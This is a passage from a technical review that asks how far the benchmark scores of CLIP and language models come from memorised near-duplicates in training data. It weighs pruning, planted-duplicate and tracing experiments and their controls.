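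CLIP has two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, a researcher embeds one caption per class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers can therefore test CLIP on an image benchmark without training it on the benchmark's labelled examples. Both networks are transformers in these experiments. The image network cuts each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and treats each square as a token.

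The training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Removing duplicates within the collection left about 200 million images and made repeated training practical. The main test was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 sketches of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. Researchers had designed it to show how models trained on ImageNet's photographs cope with an unfamiliar style. CLIP did far better on it than those models, but the web contains many sketches, so the style may have been familiar to CLIP.

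### Nearest-neighbour similarity

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how close each test image $t_i$ is to its nearest neighbour in the training set $D$:

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x).$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings from another CLIP model. It reflects both what a picture shows and its style. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

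CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. As with the correlations in text, part of this increase may come from differences in how hard the sketches are to classify.

The researchers then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images and retrained. Accuracy on sketches fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to the sketches than when they removed images at random. When they removed the 100 million least similar images, accuracy did not fall (50.2%, compared with 48.6% for the full 200 million). But even the smallest cut by similarity removes far more than near-copies, because the 50 million images closest to the sketches are a quarter of the collection and include many ordinary images of the same objects.

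### Pruning to ImageNet's similarity gap

To isolate the closest matches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a principled cut-off. They took it from ImageNet, since the sketches were unfamiliar to models trained on its photographs. Their term for the full set of nearest-neighbour similarities between a training set and a test set is the "similarity gap". The procedure has four steps:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to the 200 million web images, so that both training sets include them.
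2. For each sketch $t_i$, find its similarity to the closest ImageNet image, $s_i(\text{ImageNet})$.
3. Remove every web image $x$ for which $s(t_i, x) > s_i(\text{ImageNet})$ for at least one sketch.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Suppose a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.55 to its closest ImageNet image, and similarities of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.52 to its three closest web images. Pruning removes the first two web images because their similarity is above 0.55, and keeps the third. Each sketch has its own cut-off, so no remaining web image is closer to a sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image. Pruning affected about 97% of the sketches, which had a closer neighbour in the web data than in ImageNet.

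This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training set. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while its accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs barely changed (68.7% to 68.3%). Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches, and one that scores 68.3% on the photographs should score roughly 14% on the sketches. The removed images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a model.

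Guessing would score 0.1% on this test, so CLIP lost about 11% of its accuracy above chance when the closest matches were removed from its training data. The memorisation hypothesis is false for ImageNet-Sketch if "closely resemble" means being more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet is.

That condition matters because matching the nearest neighbour does not match the number of neighbours. After pruning, the web data still held about 8.9 million images close to the cut-off for some sketch, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. A model that answers by averaging over many moderately similar images would have lost little. The similarity measure could also have missed some close matches. The researchers found that it largely agreed with a larger CLIP model, but models of the same family may miss the same matches.

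### Copies of test images and images in the same style

One result in the first study had already suggested that style matters independently of close copies. When the researchers pruned the data against ImageNet-R, a separate test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch also fell, from 50.2% to 46.9%.

A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), distinguished two ways in which training data can overlap with a test. Sample contamination means the data contain the test images or near-copies of them. Domain contamination means the data contain other images of the same general type, such as sketches of different objects. The first study dealt only with sample contamination.

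To remove a whole style, the researchers built a classifier to recognise it. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept the fine textures of a photograph, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on 13,000 of the labelled images and used the rest to choose a threshold and check the results. On the validation images, 98% of those the classifier accepted as natural were natural, but it also rejected more than half of all natural images. The researchers then applied it to the 200 million web images and kept 57 million as a training set, which they named LAION-Natural.

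The researchers trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on 57 million random images from the same collection. The results below are averages over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions. They also used their classifiers to clean the test sets, because some sets of drawings contained photographs and vice versa.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned tests |
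|---|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half on the original tests and by more than half on the cleaned ones, but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

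The last row is the most informative comparison. Unlike LAION-Natural, the random set contains both clear renditions and many ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements. Swapping in renditions alone restored the lost accuracy. The researchers did not balance the kinds of object in the two sets, but a shortage of particular objects should also have lowered accuracy on natural images.

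### How both results can hold

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* presents its findings as a direct challenge to the first study, but the measurements are compatible because the two studies removed different things. When the researchers ran their classifiers on the first study's pruned training sets, they found that 11 to 13 million clear renditions remained. In the set pruned against ImageNet-R, pruning had removed about 2.4 million and left 13.3 million. A CLIP model trained without the closest matches to a violin sketch could still learn from less similar violin sketches and from millions of other drawings.

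Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings therefore depends on having drawings in the training data, and little of it on close copies. This dependence is a similarity effect, but it is poor evidence for memorisation, because two different kinds of model would fail without drawings: one that compared each sketch with many stored sketches of the same object, and one that had learned from drawings how outlines represent objects.

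In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested cases between the two. They combined a base set of mostly natural images with controlled amounts of other styles, then measured accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of object classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
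| The other styles, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| The other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The first and last rows differ by 24.8 points, and 17.4 of those came without adding any sketches of the tested objects. Much of the benefit of familiar style therefore carried over between objects or between styles, which is hard to explain by near-copies. The model may still have relied on similar examples, because the other styles included the tested objects, and a clip-art violin has much in common with a sketched one. The main runs used an older type of image network that is not a transformer, but a check with a vision transformer gave consistent results.

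The same experiments showed how removing images can give misleading results. When the training data included sketches of some possible answers but none of the tested objects, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut based on the assumption that a sketch always shows one of the objects sketched in its training data. Consistent with this, accuracy rose to 36.9% when they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't possible answers. Removing part of a category can therefore teach a model something false about the missing part, and the resulting errors can look like a failure to generalise.

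As with the removed squares of sums, whether a model appears to generalise well depends on the width of the gap between the test images and the remaining training images. A researcher who reports only one width can make the same model look good or bad at generalising by choosing that width.

### Random removal as a control

To separate the loss of a neighbourhood $N$ from the loss of data in general, researchers compare it with the loss of a random set $R$ of the same size:

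$$\Delta = A(D \setminus R) - A(D \setminus N),$$

where $A$ is test accuracy after training on the data in brackets. The second CLIP study made this type of comparison by training on a random set of 57 million images. The first had random controls for its cuts of 50 million images or more, but not for the cut of 8.3 million.

The missing control probably makes little difference. Removing duplicates had already halved LAION-400M and lowered sketch accuracy by less than one point, so removing a random 4% should reduce it very little. Random variation between training runs is also an unlikely explanation. Models trained on four other pruned sets, each missing fewer than 400,000 images, scored between 49.6% and 50.5% on sketches, well above 44.8%.

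A random control corrects for the amount of data removed but not for its quality. Images that resemble a benchmark might be better training material in general, and removing them would then lower accuracy on any test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in their first study with two tests of handwritten and photographed digits. In several cases, removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch or to ImageNet's photographs raised accuracy on digits, so those images were not better for every purpose.

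### The nearest equivalents in text

Language researchers have run both narrow and wide removals, though rarely to test for memorisation. In a narrow one, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed training text that overlapped with benchmarks, and test items that overlapped with the training data, to check whether contamination explained the benefit of a method for selecting training data. Contamination did not explain it; in one comparison, dropping the overlapping test items changed the method's advantage over random selection from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points. This result covers only the difference between two models, not how much of either model's accuracy comes from memory. Searches for overlapping text also miss most semantic duplicates.

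Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered much more broadly, removing medical content from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. This shows that the models depended on text about medicine, which is where medical facts have to come from, but it doesn't show that they depended on close matches to the exam questions.

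Removing a broad range of training data can also remove practice with a test's format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) checked for this after filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of pretraining. The researchers trained both the filtered and the unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered. The filtered model still did significantly worse on the biology questions, so unfamiliarity with multiple choice did not explain the gap.

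The text experiment most like the two CLIP studies concerns translation. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed all documents containing two languages, about 2% of their corpus, and trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch. Translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Scores on reasoning tests stayed about the same, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

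Restoring only the removed documents with matching translations, which made up 14% of the bilingual material, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring only those that merely mixed languages, which were five times as common, raised it to just 12.4. The type of example therefore mattered far more than the amount. Removing bilingual documents had also weakened the models' internal match between individual words in different languages much more than between whole sentences. This suggests that the models had been using translated documents to learn which words correspond, although they may also have recalled some stored phrases.

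In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) found that a model can learn part of a skill from data that contain no examples of it. They trained small transformers on chess games in which no player is ever in check. At the first check of a new game, the models' highest-ranked legal reply was the move played in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

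However, looking only at legal replies overstates how well the models do. Another model was given games with checks as input but was not trained on how to reply to them. It learned much about good moves but not that a check must be answered, and it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Marosi and Antal also cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with an unfiltered model that predicted other text equally well, which is a stricter control than matching the amount of data. The filtered model's programs compiled 18% of the time, against 45% for the unfiltered model. When the researchers restored the Rust documents, the filtered model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the training tokens that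 the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Similarly, the second CLIP study found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Both results suggest that models build new skills on general ones, which storing separate cases would not explain.

Training only on old text creates the widest gap between training and test data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. This model and smaller ones of the same kind were given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each HumanEval exercise. All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the modern web did far better. The old text also contains many scanning errors, which slow learning,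 and some later material leaked in. Still, the models solved some exercises that were very unlikely to be in their training data.

Testing the memorisation hypothesis in language models would require first removing the semantic duplicates of a benchmark's items from the training data, then removing progressively less similar examples in stages. None of these experiments does this.

### Why such retraining is rare for language models

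The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. For the second CLIP study, the researchers trained about 28 models in roughly 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or under 300 hours per model. Shao and colleagues needed 6,144 A100 hours for each of their 12 language models, which were small by current standards and trained on 143 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On that basis, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 million A100 hours. A minimal test compares the original model with models trained after one narrow cut, one wide cut and a random control for each cut, so it requires at least four new training runs if the original already exists.

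Finding what to remove also takes a lot of computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes comparing every pretraining document with every benchmark example as computationally prohibitive, and uses a sample instead. A sample is enough to estimate how common duplicates are, but a removal test has to find nearly all of them, because a model may learn from the few that remain.

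## Adding duplicates to the training data in known amounts

Few researchers can afford to retrain a language model without the duplicates of a benchmark's items, but adding duplicates takes little compute. A researcher trains an existing model a little further on duplicates of chosen test items, then compares its score with that of the same model trained without them. Most of the fine-tuning runs by Spiesberger and colleagues took two or three hours on eight graphics processors. The researcher also chooses how many duplicates to add, how closely they resemble the test items and when the model trains on them, three things nobody controls in a web crawl.

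### Seen, unseen and control scores

The researcher splits a benchmark in half at random and adds duplicates of only one half to the training data. The items in that half are called "seen", even if the model trains only on reworded versions of them. The design needs at least three training runs from the same starting model. One includes the duplicates, a clean run replaces them with ordinary data, and a third replaces them with texts that resemble the items but don't duplicate them. The researcher tests each model on both halves of the benchmark and on a control benchmark.

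Let $S$ be accuracy on seen items and $U$ accuracy on unseen ones. The benefit that comes from having duplicates of the very item in question is

$$(S_{\text{dup}} - S_{\text{clean}}) - (U_{\text{dup}} - U_{\text{clean}}).$$

If this item-specific gain is large and appears only with exact copies, the model is probably recalling answers. Equal gains on both halves with no change in the control score suggest shallow generalisation, while gains that extend to the control benchmark suggest broader learning. Instance-based generalisation is harder to recognise, so a researcher should also check how gains on the unseen half vary with similarity to the seen half. If the model is generalising this way, reworded copies should help on the seen items, and the unseen items most similar to a seen one should gain more than the rest.

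A random split does not keep the held-out items unseen when items come in families that share text. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted several test sets in the pretraining data of new models. One was ELLie, which tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Models trained without the planted texts scored close to zero on it, while models trained with them scored above 50% even on items that had never been planted. Many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question, so the training data included items from the same families as the "unseen" ones. Researchers should assign each family as a whole to one half of the split.

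### Duplicates of MuSR, MBPP and ZebraLogic

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the design to three benchmarks. For the MuSR murder mysteries, they made semantic duplicates from the tree of facts behind each story. Some duplicates retold the story from the same tree, while others also changed one branch, or every branch about the innocent suspect, without changing who was guilty. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, reworded the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, so that a puzzle about colours might become one about shapes.

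Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote out the reasoning for each duplicate, and the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 trained on the questions and these worked answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where there were several versions. "Neighbours" are the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the benchmark by embedding. Runs without duplicates have no seen items, so they have only one benchmark score.

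| Benchmark (control) | Added data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Neighbours | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
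| | Neighbours | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Neighbours | – | 22.9 | – |

On MuSR, the gain of about 20 points was the same for seen and unseen mysteries, whichever kind of duplicate the model trained on. A model that answered from stored copies would have done better on the seen half. With 125 mysteries in each half, the gap between the halves has a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from having seen a particular mystery.

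On MBPP, exact copies produced an item-specific gain of 14 points, which looks like recall. Semantic duplicates helped both halves about equally and raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call this gain surprising. However, they had told Claude Opus 4.5 to write solutions that differed in structure from the original and from one another, with a comment above each line explaining it. The duplicates were therefore also good programming lessons, which may explain the gain. HumanEval is also so similar to MBPP that some of its exercises may closely resemble the duplicates, which would make it a poor control.

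The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret. Exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, somewhat more on the seen half. Semantic duplicates had almost no effect, except when the researchers combined all three changes, which lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and worked answers too different from the real test. But Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles word for word, so many "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. We can't tell how a model without that exposure would have responded.

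### What the neighbours and the controls can show

For MuSR, training on other mysteries from the same generator was enough to produce the gains, even without duplicates. The unseen half of MuSR had no duplicates in the added data, yet performance on it improved as much as on the seen half. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the neighbour runs that duplication drives the gains and that similarity alone does not. For MuSR, this goes too far, because the neighbour runs were a weaker test of similarity. The texts in Olmo 3's data closest to the MuSR mysteries were not very close, and none of them was a MuSR-like problem.

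The neighbour runs also differed from the others in that a much stronger model wrote the reasoning that came with the duplicates. The quality of this reasoning mattered, since accuracy on MuSR after training was 86% to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it and 81% to 83% when OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1 mini did. Claude Opus 4.5 itself scored 91.6%, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.0%. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned how a better model works through a mystery. To separate this from the effect of duplicates, a researcher could have the same teacher solve newly generated mysteries and train another copy of Olmo 3 on the solutions.

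On ZebraLogic, training on neighbours lowered accuracy by 14 points. Further training can evidently damage a skill even when nothing is wrong with the added text, so a model given the same amount of training without duplicates is a better baseline for measuring their effect than the starting model.

The control benchmarks were also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so a model could get much better at logic puzzles without improving on it. A useful control tests the same skill as the benchmark, and the model's initial score on it is well above chance but leaves room for improvement.

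### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

The runs above used only duplicates, which no developer would do by accident. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into ordinary instruction data. For each test item, they added four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated from searching Olmo 3's data. They made three training sets of 10,000 examples each. The first was clean. In the second, they replaced 500 examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and in the third they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. They trained three base models, which had no earlier instruction training, for ten passes through the data.

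The last column of the table is the item-specific gain from the formula above, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Duplicates added | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Item-specific gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 52.5 | 51.0 | |
| | Semantic | 69.4 | 62.4 | 5.5 |
| | Exact | 75.5 | 51.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.4 | 59.0 | |
| | Semantic | 73.6 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
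| | Exact | 99.2 | 65.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 62.3 | 63.3 | |
| | Semantic | 77.6 | 74.7 | 3.9 |
| | Exact | 100.0 | 75.0 | 26.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was significant in a paired test on the individual questions. Most of the gain on seen mysteries also appeared on unseen ones. Exact copies produced large gains specific to the copied mysteries. The two Qwen models answered at least 99% of these correctly, more than Claude Opus 4.5 did, which is very hard to explain unless they had stored the answers.

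One likely reason that exact copies of MuSR produced no item-specific gain in the earlier runs is that the models had less exposure to them. With four copies and ten passes, each model was trained on each seen mystery 40 times, whereas the earlier runs made at most six passes. The earlier runs also used a fine-tuning method that updates far fewer parameters, which may limit how much the network can store.

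The result for Olmo 3 is less secure than those for the Qwen models. Halfway through training, the clean model and the one with semantic duplicates did about equally well on unseen mysteries (57.4% and 56.5%). By the end, the model with duplicates had gained 6 points and the clean model had lost 6, so about half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. The clean model ended at about 50%, the score expected from guessing, since each mystery has two suspects.

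It is also doubtful that ordinary training data contains this many duplicates. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data and used the rate estimated for MBPP, which may itself be much too high. And because they added duplicates of all 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one kind of puzzle. Accuracy on unseen items probably depends more on this total than on the four duplicates per item.

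### Practice at the task without duplicates

A developer could raise a model's benchmark score by training it on many questions of the same kind, without including any of the benchmark's items. A model trained on multiple-choice questions will make fewer mistakes with the format and may do better on any multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and conclude that it confounds evaluation and emergence. Spiesberger and colleagues describe it as related to shallow generalisation.

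In a split-half experiment, it can be impossible to tell the effect of practice at the task from the effect of overlap with particular test items. For an unseen mystery, duplicates of other mysteries are practice at the task, so scores on the unseen half can improve even without duplicates of any test item. One remedy is to give the clean run the same amount of practice on fresh items of the same type. If the run with duplicates still does better on the seen half, the advantage comes from overlap with particular test items. When comparing finished models, a researcher can give all of them the same practice before the test.

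If a model's score rises because it has practised the format, the score may overstate how well the model reasons in general. But the rise doesn't by itself mean that the model is drawing on stored examples that match the test items, as it would be under the memorisation hypothesis.

### How much an altered copy counts

Fine-tuning experiments usually compare a few kinds of duplicate, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured on a continuous scale how the effect of a copy declines as it differs more from the original. They had a language model write passages of 100 tokens. For each passage, they tossed a coin to decide whether to add it to the training data together with altered copies or leave out all of its versions. They then continued pretraining an existing model on these data.

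To measure memorisation, they checked how well the model's probabilities distinguished the passages it had trained on from those it had not. They also repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies, which let them convert the effect of altered copies into a number of exact ones:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{exact copies with the same effect}}{\text{altered copies}}.$$

If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, $\rho$ is 0.6.

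Small changes to a copy reduced its effect on memorisation surprisingly little. With one random token inserted after every 20 tokens of the original, an altered copy counted for 0.83 of an exact one ($\rho = 0.83$). With a tenth of the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.60 to 0.65 in the two models whose values Shilov and colleagues quote. Copies with half their tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. The researchers use the term "mosaic memory" for memorising a sequence by piecing together partial copies. Token order mattered more, as reversing the relative order of only 10% of token pairs reduced $\rho$ to about 0.53.

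Paraphrasing preserved much less of the effect. Paraphrases by three language models counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that shared the most word sequences with the original counted the most. Replacing 15 of the 100 tokens at random, which often ruins the sense, preserved more of the effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases. Replacing ten tokens with words that fitted the context, instead of random ones, raised $\rho$ only from 0.54 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning.

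These values measure recall of a text and can't be applied directly to test accuracy, because the passages had no question to solve and nothing to learn beyond the words themselves. The models were also small, with one to three billion parameters. In the fine-tuning results, semantic duplicates of MuSR and MBPP share few word sequences with the test items, so they should do little for recall. Yet they raised accuracy on unseen items about as much as exact copies did on MuSR, and somewhat more on MBPP. This suggests that they raised accuracy mostly by teaching the model something other than the text of the items.

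Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a public training collection from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose passages that still occurred about 1,000 times word for word. Each had on average another 4,000 versions that differed by at most 14 edits, many of them from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French towns. Because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text, few test items will have nearly as many altered copies.

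### Test questions planted in pretraining

Fine-tuning places duplicates at the end of training, when the model has no time to forget them. Wei and colleagues instead inserted texts throughout the pretraining of their Hubble models, which have about one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each model, they trained another on almost the same data without the inserted texts. Before inserting the test items, they removed training documents that already matched them. They assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer duplication levels for small test sets.

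In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests: PopQA (short factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and PIQA (everyday physical problems). Accuracy on items with no copies rose little or not at all, and on WinoGrande it fell. This is the pattern expected from memory of specific items, unlike the gains on unseen MuSR mysteries.

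WinoGrande provides the clearest evidence. Its items come in pairs with almost the same wording but opposite answers. A pair might be "The mug didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big", where the answer is "mug", and the same sentence with "small", where it is "box". Wei and colleagues added one member of each pair to the training data with the correct answer filled in, then tested the models on its twin. The models did worse on these twins than on items for which they had seen neither version. A model that had learned how to solve such sentences would have done better on the twins, or at least no worse. Choosing the answer of the most similar stored sentence would produce this error.

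The models' memory of the items also depended on the format they were trained in. When the researchers added WinoGrande items to the training data as multiple-choice questions and tested the models on the same items as sentences with a gap, accuracy fell as the number of copies increased.

Results for paraphrases depended on the material. Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and of invented biographies. On the original MMLU questions, these models did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues obtained large gains by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on paraphrases of MMLU, but that model was already well above chance and went through the paraphrases many times at the end of training. The larger Hubble model scored only 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, against 25% for guessing, so it may have been unable to use the paraphrases. With biographies, the larger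 model could recall many personal details when given only a name, and at high doses it did this better after training on varied paraphrases than on identical copies. Varied wording may thus help a model store a fact in a form it can use in new contexts, even though it does little for recall of the original text.

Two differences could explain why planted Hubble items helped so little with unseen ones. The planted items gave answers without reasoning, while the MuSR duplicates included detailed solutions. All the planted texts together also made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, compared with 5% for the MuSR duplicates in the mixed fine-tuning data.

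### Dilution and forgetting

The effect of a given number of copies depends on the amount of other training data. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies, as the table shows for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that the model gives a higher probability per token to a randomly chosen planted MMLU question than to one that never appeared in training, so 50% means no detectable memory.

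| Model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | 52% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| 8 billion parameters | 53% | 63% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Memorisation also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. In smaller models trained on them only in the first quarter, the researchers could no longer detect memorisation at the end of training. Models given the texts only in the last quarter memorised more than models given them throughout.

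In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how benchmark scores change when test items appear in the training data up to 144 times. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, even a little contamination inflated scores. With more than five times as much data, models could forget items that had appeared 144 times. Developers now often train well beyond this point because smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run.

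For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens is slightly more than the Chinchilla amount, so the runs at five times the Chinchilla amount must have used models with about 400 million parameters or fewer. Bordt and colleagues report that results from continued pretraining of OLMo-7B, a larger open model, agreed with their findings. The smaller Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens had about 22 times the Chinchilla amount, yet every question with 256 copies could still be detected from its probabilities. The two results are compatible because a question can become slightly more probable without changing the model's answer. Some of the Hubble copies also came late in training.

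Bordt and colleagues used weight decay to extend their conclusion to models they could not retrain. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the share of an early update that directly survives later shrinking is

$$\prod_t (1 - \eta_t \lambda).$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot examples faster than this product shrank, so the product gives a cautious estimate of forgetting. By this estimate, many large models, including Meta's Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the start of their training.

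A model can forget an example but keep what it learned from that example. Later training data will keep reinforcing a method that also helps with that data, but not the wording of one test item. The argument about forgetting also doesn't cover items that recur throughout a web crawl, or copies that arrive at the end of training, as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data did.

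### From a planted dose to an existing score

Planted duplicates show what a model can do with copies. The memorisation hypothesis is about how much of a score the model already has comes from them. Let $A(c)$ be accuracy after training with $c$ duplicates of each test item, and let $c_0$ be the number already in the data. Planting $d$ more measures

$$A(c_0 + d) - A(c_0), \quad \text{whereas the hypothesis concerns} \quad A(c_0) - A(0).$$

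The effect of adding duplicates can differ greatly from the contribution of those already in the training data. Suppose accuracy follows $A(c) = 80 - 40e^{-c/4}$, where $c$ is the number of duplicates per item, so that it starts at 40% and approaches 80% as duplicates are added. A model with 20 natural duplicates per item scores 79.7%. Those duplicates account for 39.7 points of its score, but planting 20 more adds only 0.3 points, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that duplicates hardly matter. For a model with no natural duplicates, planting 20 per item adds 39.7 points, although duplicates contributed nothing to its original score.

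Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the 20-point gain from adding them is not evidence that the model's original score of 66% came from memory. Every MBPP item already had natural duplicates in the data, so the modest gains from adding more could understate how much Olmo 3 had already drawn from them. The paraphrases that Kirchenbauer and colleagues planted have the same limitation, since Llama 2 7B's pretraining data may have included versions of the MMLU questions.

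Estimating $A(0)$ requires a model that never trained on the duplicates. For planted items, the Hubble models meet this requirement because each model trained on the items has a twin trained without them. For a benchmark with natural duplicates, a researcher could measure a dose curve with planted duplicates and use it to estimate the effect of however many natural ones the training data contains. The planted duplicates would have to match the natural ones in wording, timing and solution quality, and the model would have to be similar in size and training length. Shilov and colleagues' conversion rates might help adjust for differences in wording, but they apply to recall, and nobody has measured equivalent rates for test accuracy.

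## Tracing an answer back to training documents

The tests so far change the training data and measure how a score changes. Tracing starts with a trained model and one of its answers, and looks for the training documents that led to that answer. If the model answered from a stored near-copy of the question, that near-copy should be among those documents.

### Matching the words of an answer

The simplest method is to search the training data for the answer's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open models. The training data of the largest, OLMo 2 32B, contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. An index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest runs of words that the answer shares with the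 training data, keeps those that are long and contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

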